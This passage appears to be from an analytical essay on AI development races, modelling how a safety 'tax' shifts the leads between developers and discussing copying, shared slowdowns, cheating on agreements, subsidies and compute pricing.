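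Sytsma's model doesn't include a safety tax and assumes that developers can deploy advanced AI reliably. But we can relate it to the copying calculation, where χ has the same role as −λx. Its simulations allow the technology gap to close by at most 30% a year. With a χ of 0.3 and a 20% growth tax, a four-month lead lasts 16 months and the restrained developer ends up eight months behind. These rates come from how quickly research in general loses its value, so they may be too slow for companies that can study each other's released models.

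At the other end of the range, the technology gap tends to widen by 50% a year because the leader's AI speeds up its own research. A lead grows if it is larger than τ / 0.5 years and shrinks if it is smaller. With a 10% tax the threshold is 2.4 months, so a four-month lead grows and a three-week lead disappears. With a 20% tax the threshold is 4.8 months, and the four-month lead disappears too. A small difference in the tax therefore determines who pulls ahead, and there may be no later chance to catch up.

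Sytsma chose most of these values because they seemed plausible, not from measurements. β and ρ range from 0 to 1 in the simulations because there is no precedent for them. We can use the conditions to decide what to watch, such as how much developers learn from customers' use, but not to determine which scenario we are in. Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more from acting while the gap is small, and that acting late rarely helps against an intelligence explosion.

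### When rivals bear the same cost

A growth penalty that slows every developer equally doesn't cause any of them to overtake another. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, the target is 24 months away, and safety measures slow both developers by 10%. The leader arrives after 26.7 months and the rival after 31.1. The lead grows to about 4.4 months because the rival also takes longer to cover the gap. Copying still erodes the lead, but no faster than it would without the safety measures.

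A shared slowdown mainly delays the developers who take part, and it preserves the order only among them. If American companies slow down by 20% and Chinese developers don't, the American companies keep their positions relative to each other, but their lead over China shrinks as in the earlier calculations.

Participants also have a reason to cheat, because the top companies are often only about three weeks apart. If a company three weeks behind secretly dropped a 20% tax, it would catch up in 15 weeks, or 13 if it also copied at a χ of 1. Inspectors would have to detect the cheating within about three months to preserve the ranking. Cheating is easier to detect on visible measures, such as a waiting period before using a new model, than on a promised share of research effort.

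### How competition sets safety spending

So far we have taken each developer's safety spending as given, but developers decide how much to spend partly based on what their rivals do. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model of this by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author. Each developer divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which makes it more competitive. In the model, safety can become more expensive as performance rises.

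Copying limits how far a careful leader can fall behind by working on safety, but it also keeps developers close together, which is when they have the strongest reason to cut safety. Safety is highest when one developer is so far ahead that it feels little pressure. It is lower when developers are evenly matched, and it can be especially low when one has a small lead, because those behind may give up safety to catch up.

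Subsidising the careful developer doesn't always improve safety. A subsidy large enough to put one developer out of reach can make safety as high as we like, but a modest subsidy may lead its rivals to take more risks. It is generally better to subsidise the developer that is ahead than one that is behind, although this depends on some of the model's assumptions. Subsidising the careful developer is typically better if its rival thinks there is almost no risk of disaster. If the two differ only moderately in how worried they are, it may be better to subsidise the rival, because the careful developer would respond by adding less risk than the rival would.

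Among identical developers, cheaper computing power raises safety only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that safety improves more when a developer increases spending on both in the same proportion. This condition is closely related to the burden exponent. If safety needs a growing share of effort as AI models grow, lower prices for computing power make developers less safe in this model, and higher prices make them safer. According to the summary, a conditional subsidy, such as a discount on computing power for developers that pass a safety audit, would probably work much better than changing prices for everyone.

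### Where joint slowdowns stand

The companies that slowed down in 2026 each decided to do so on their own. No rival had to match OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's delay to pretraining, so both companies gave up part of their competitive position.

Both have since asked for shared rules. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period before a new model can help develop the next. It would delay each American company by about the same amount of time, so it would mostly preserve their order, but it wouldn't bind developers in China. Including them would require an international agreement, which Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years would probably need anyway.

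The number of parties such an agreement needs depends on how quickly capabilities spread. Fogelson and colleagues note that if followers keep catching up, regulation may require compliance from many developers, or enforcement through hardware, which would need substantial new technology and political will. A few leading companies could still gain time by slowing down together if the others depend on copying them, because the others can't copy a model before the leaders build it. Once the leaders have built and released a model, an agreement among them does little to stop its capabilities from spreading.
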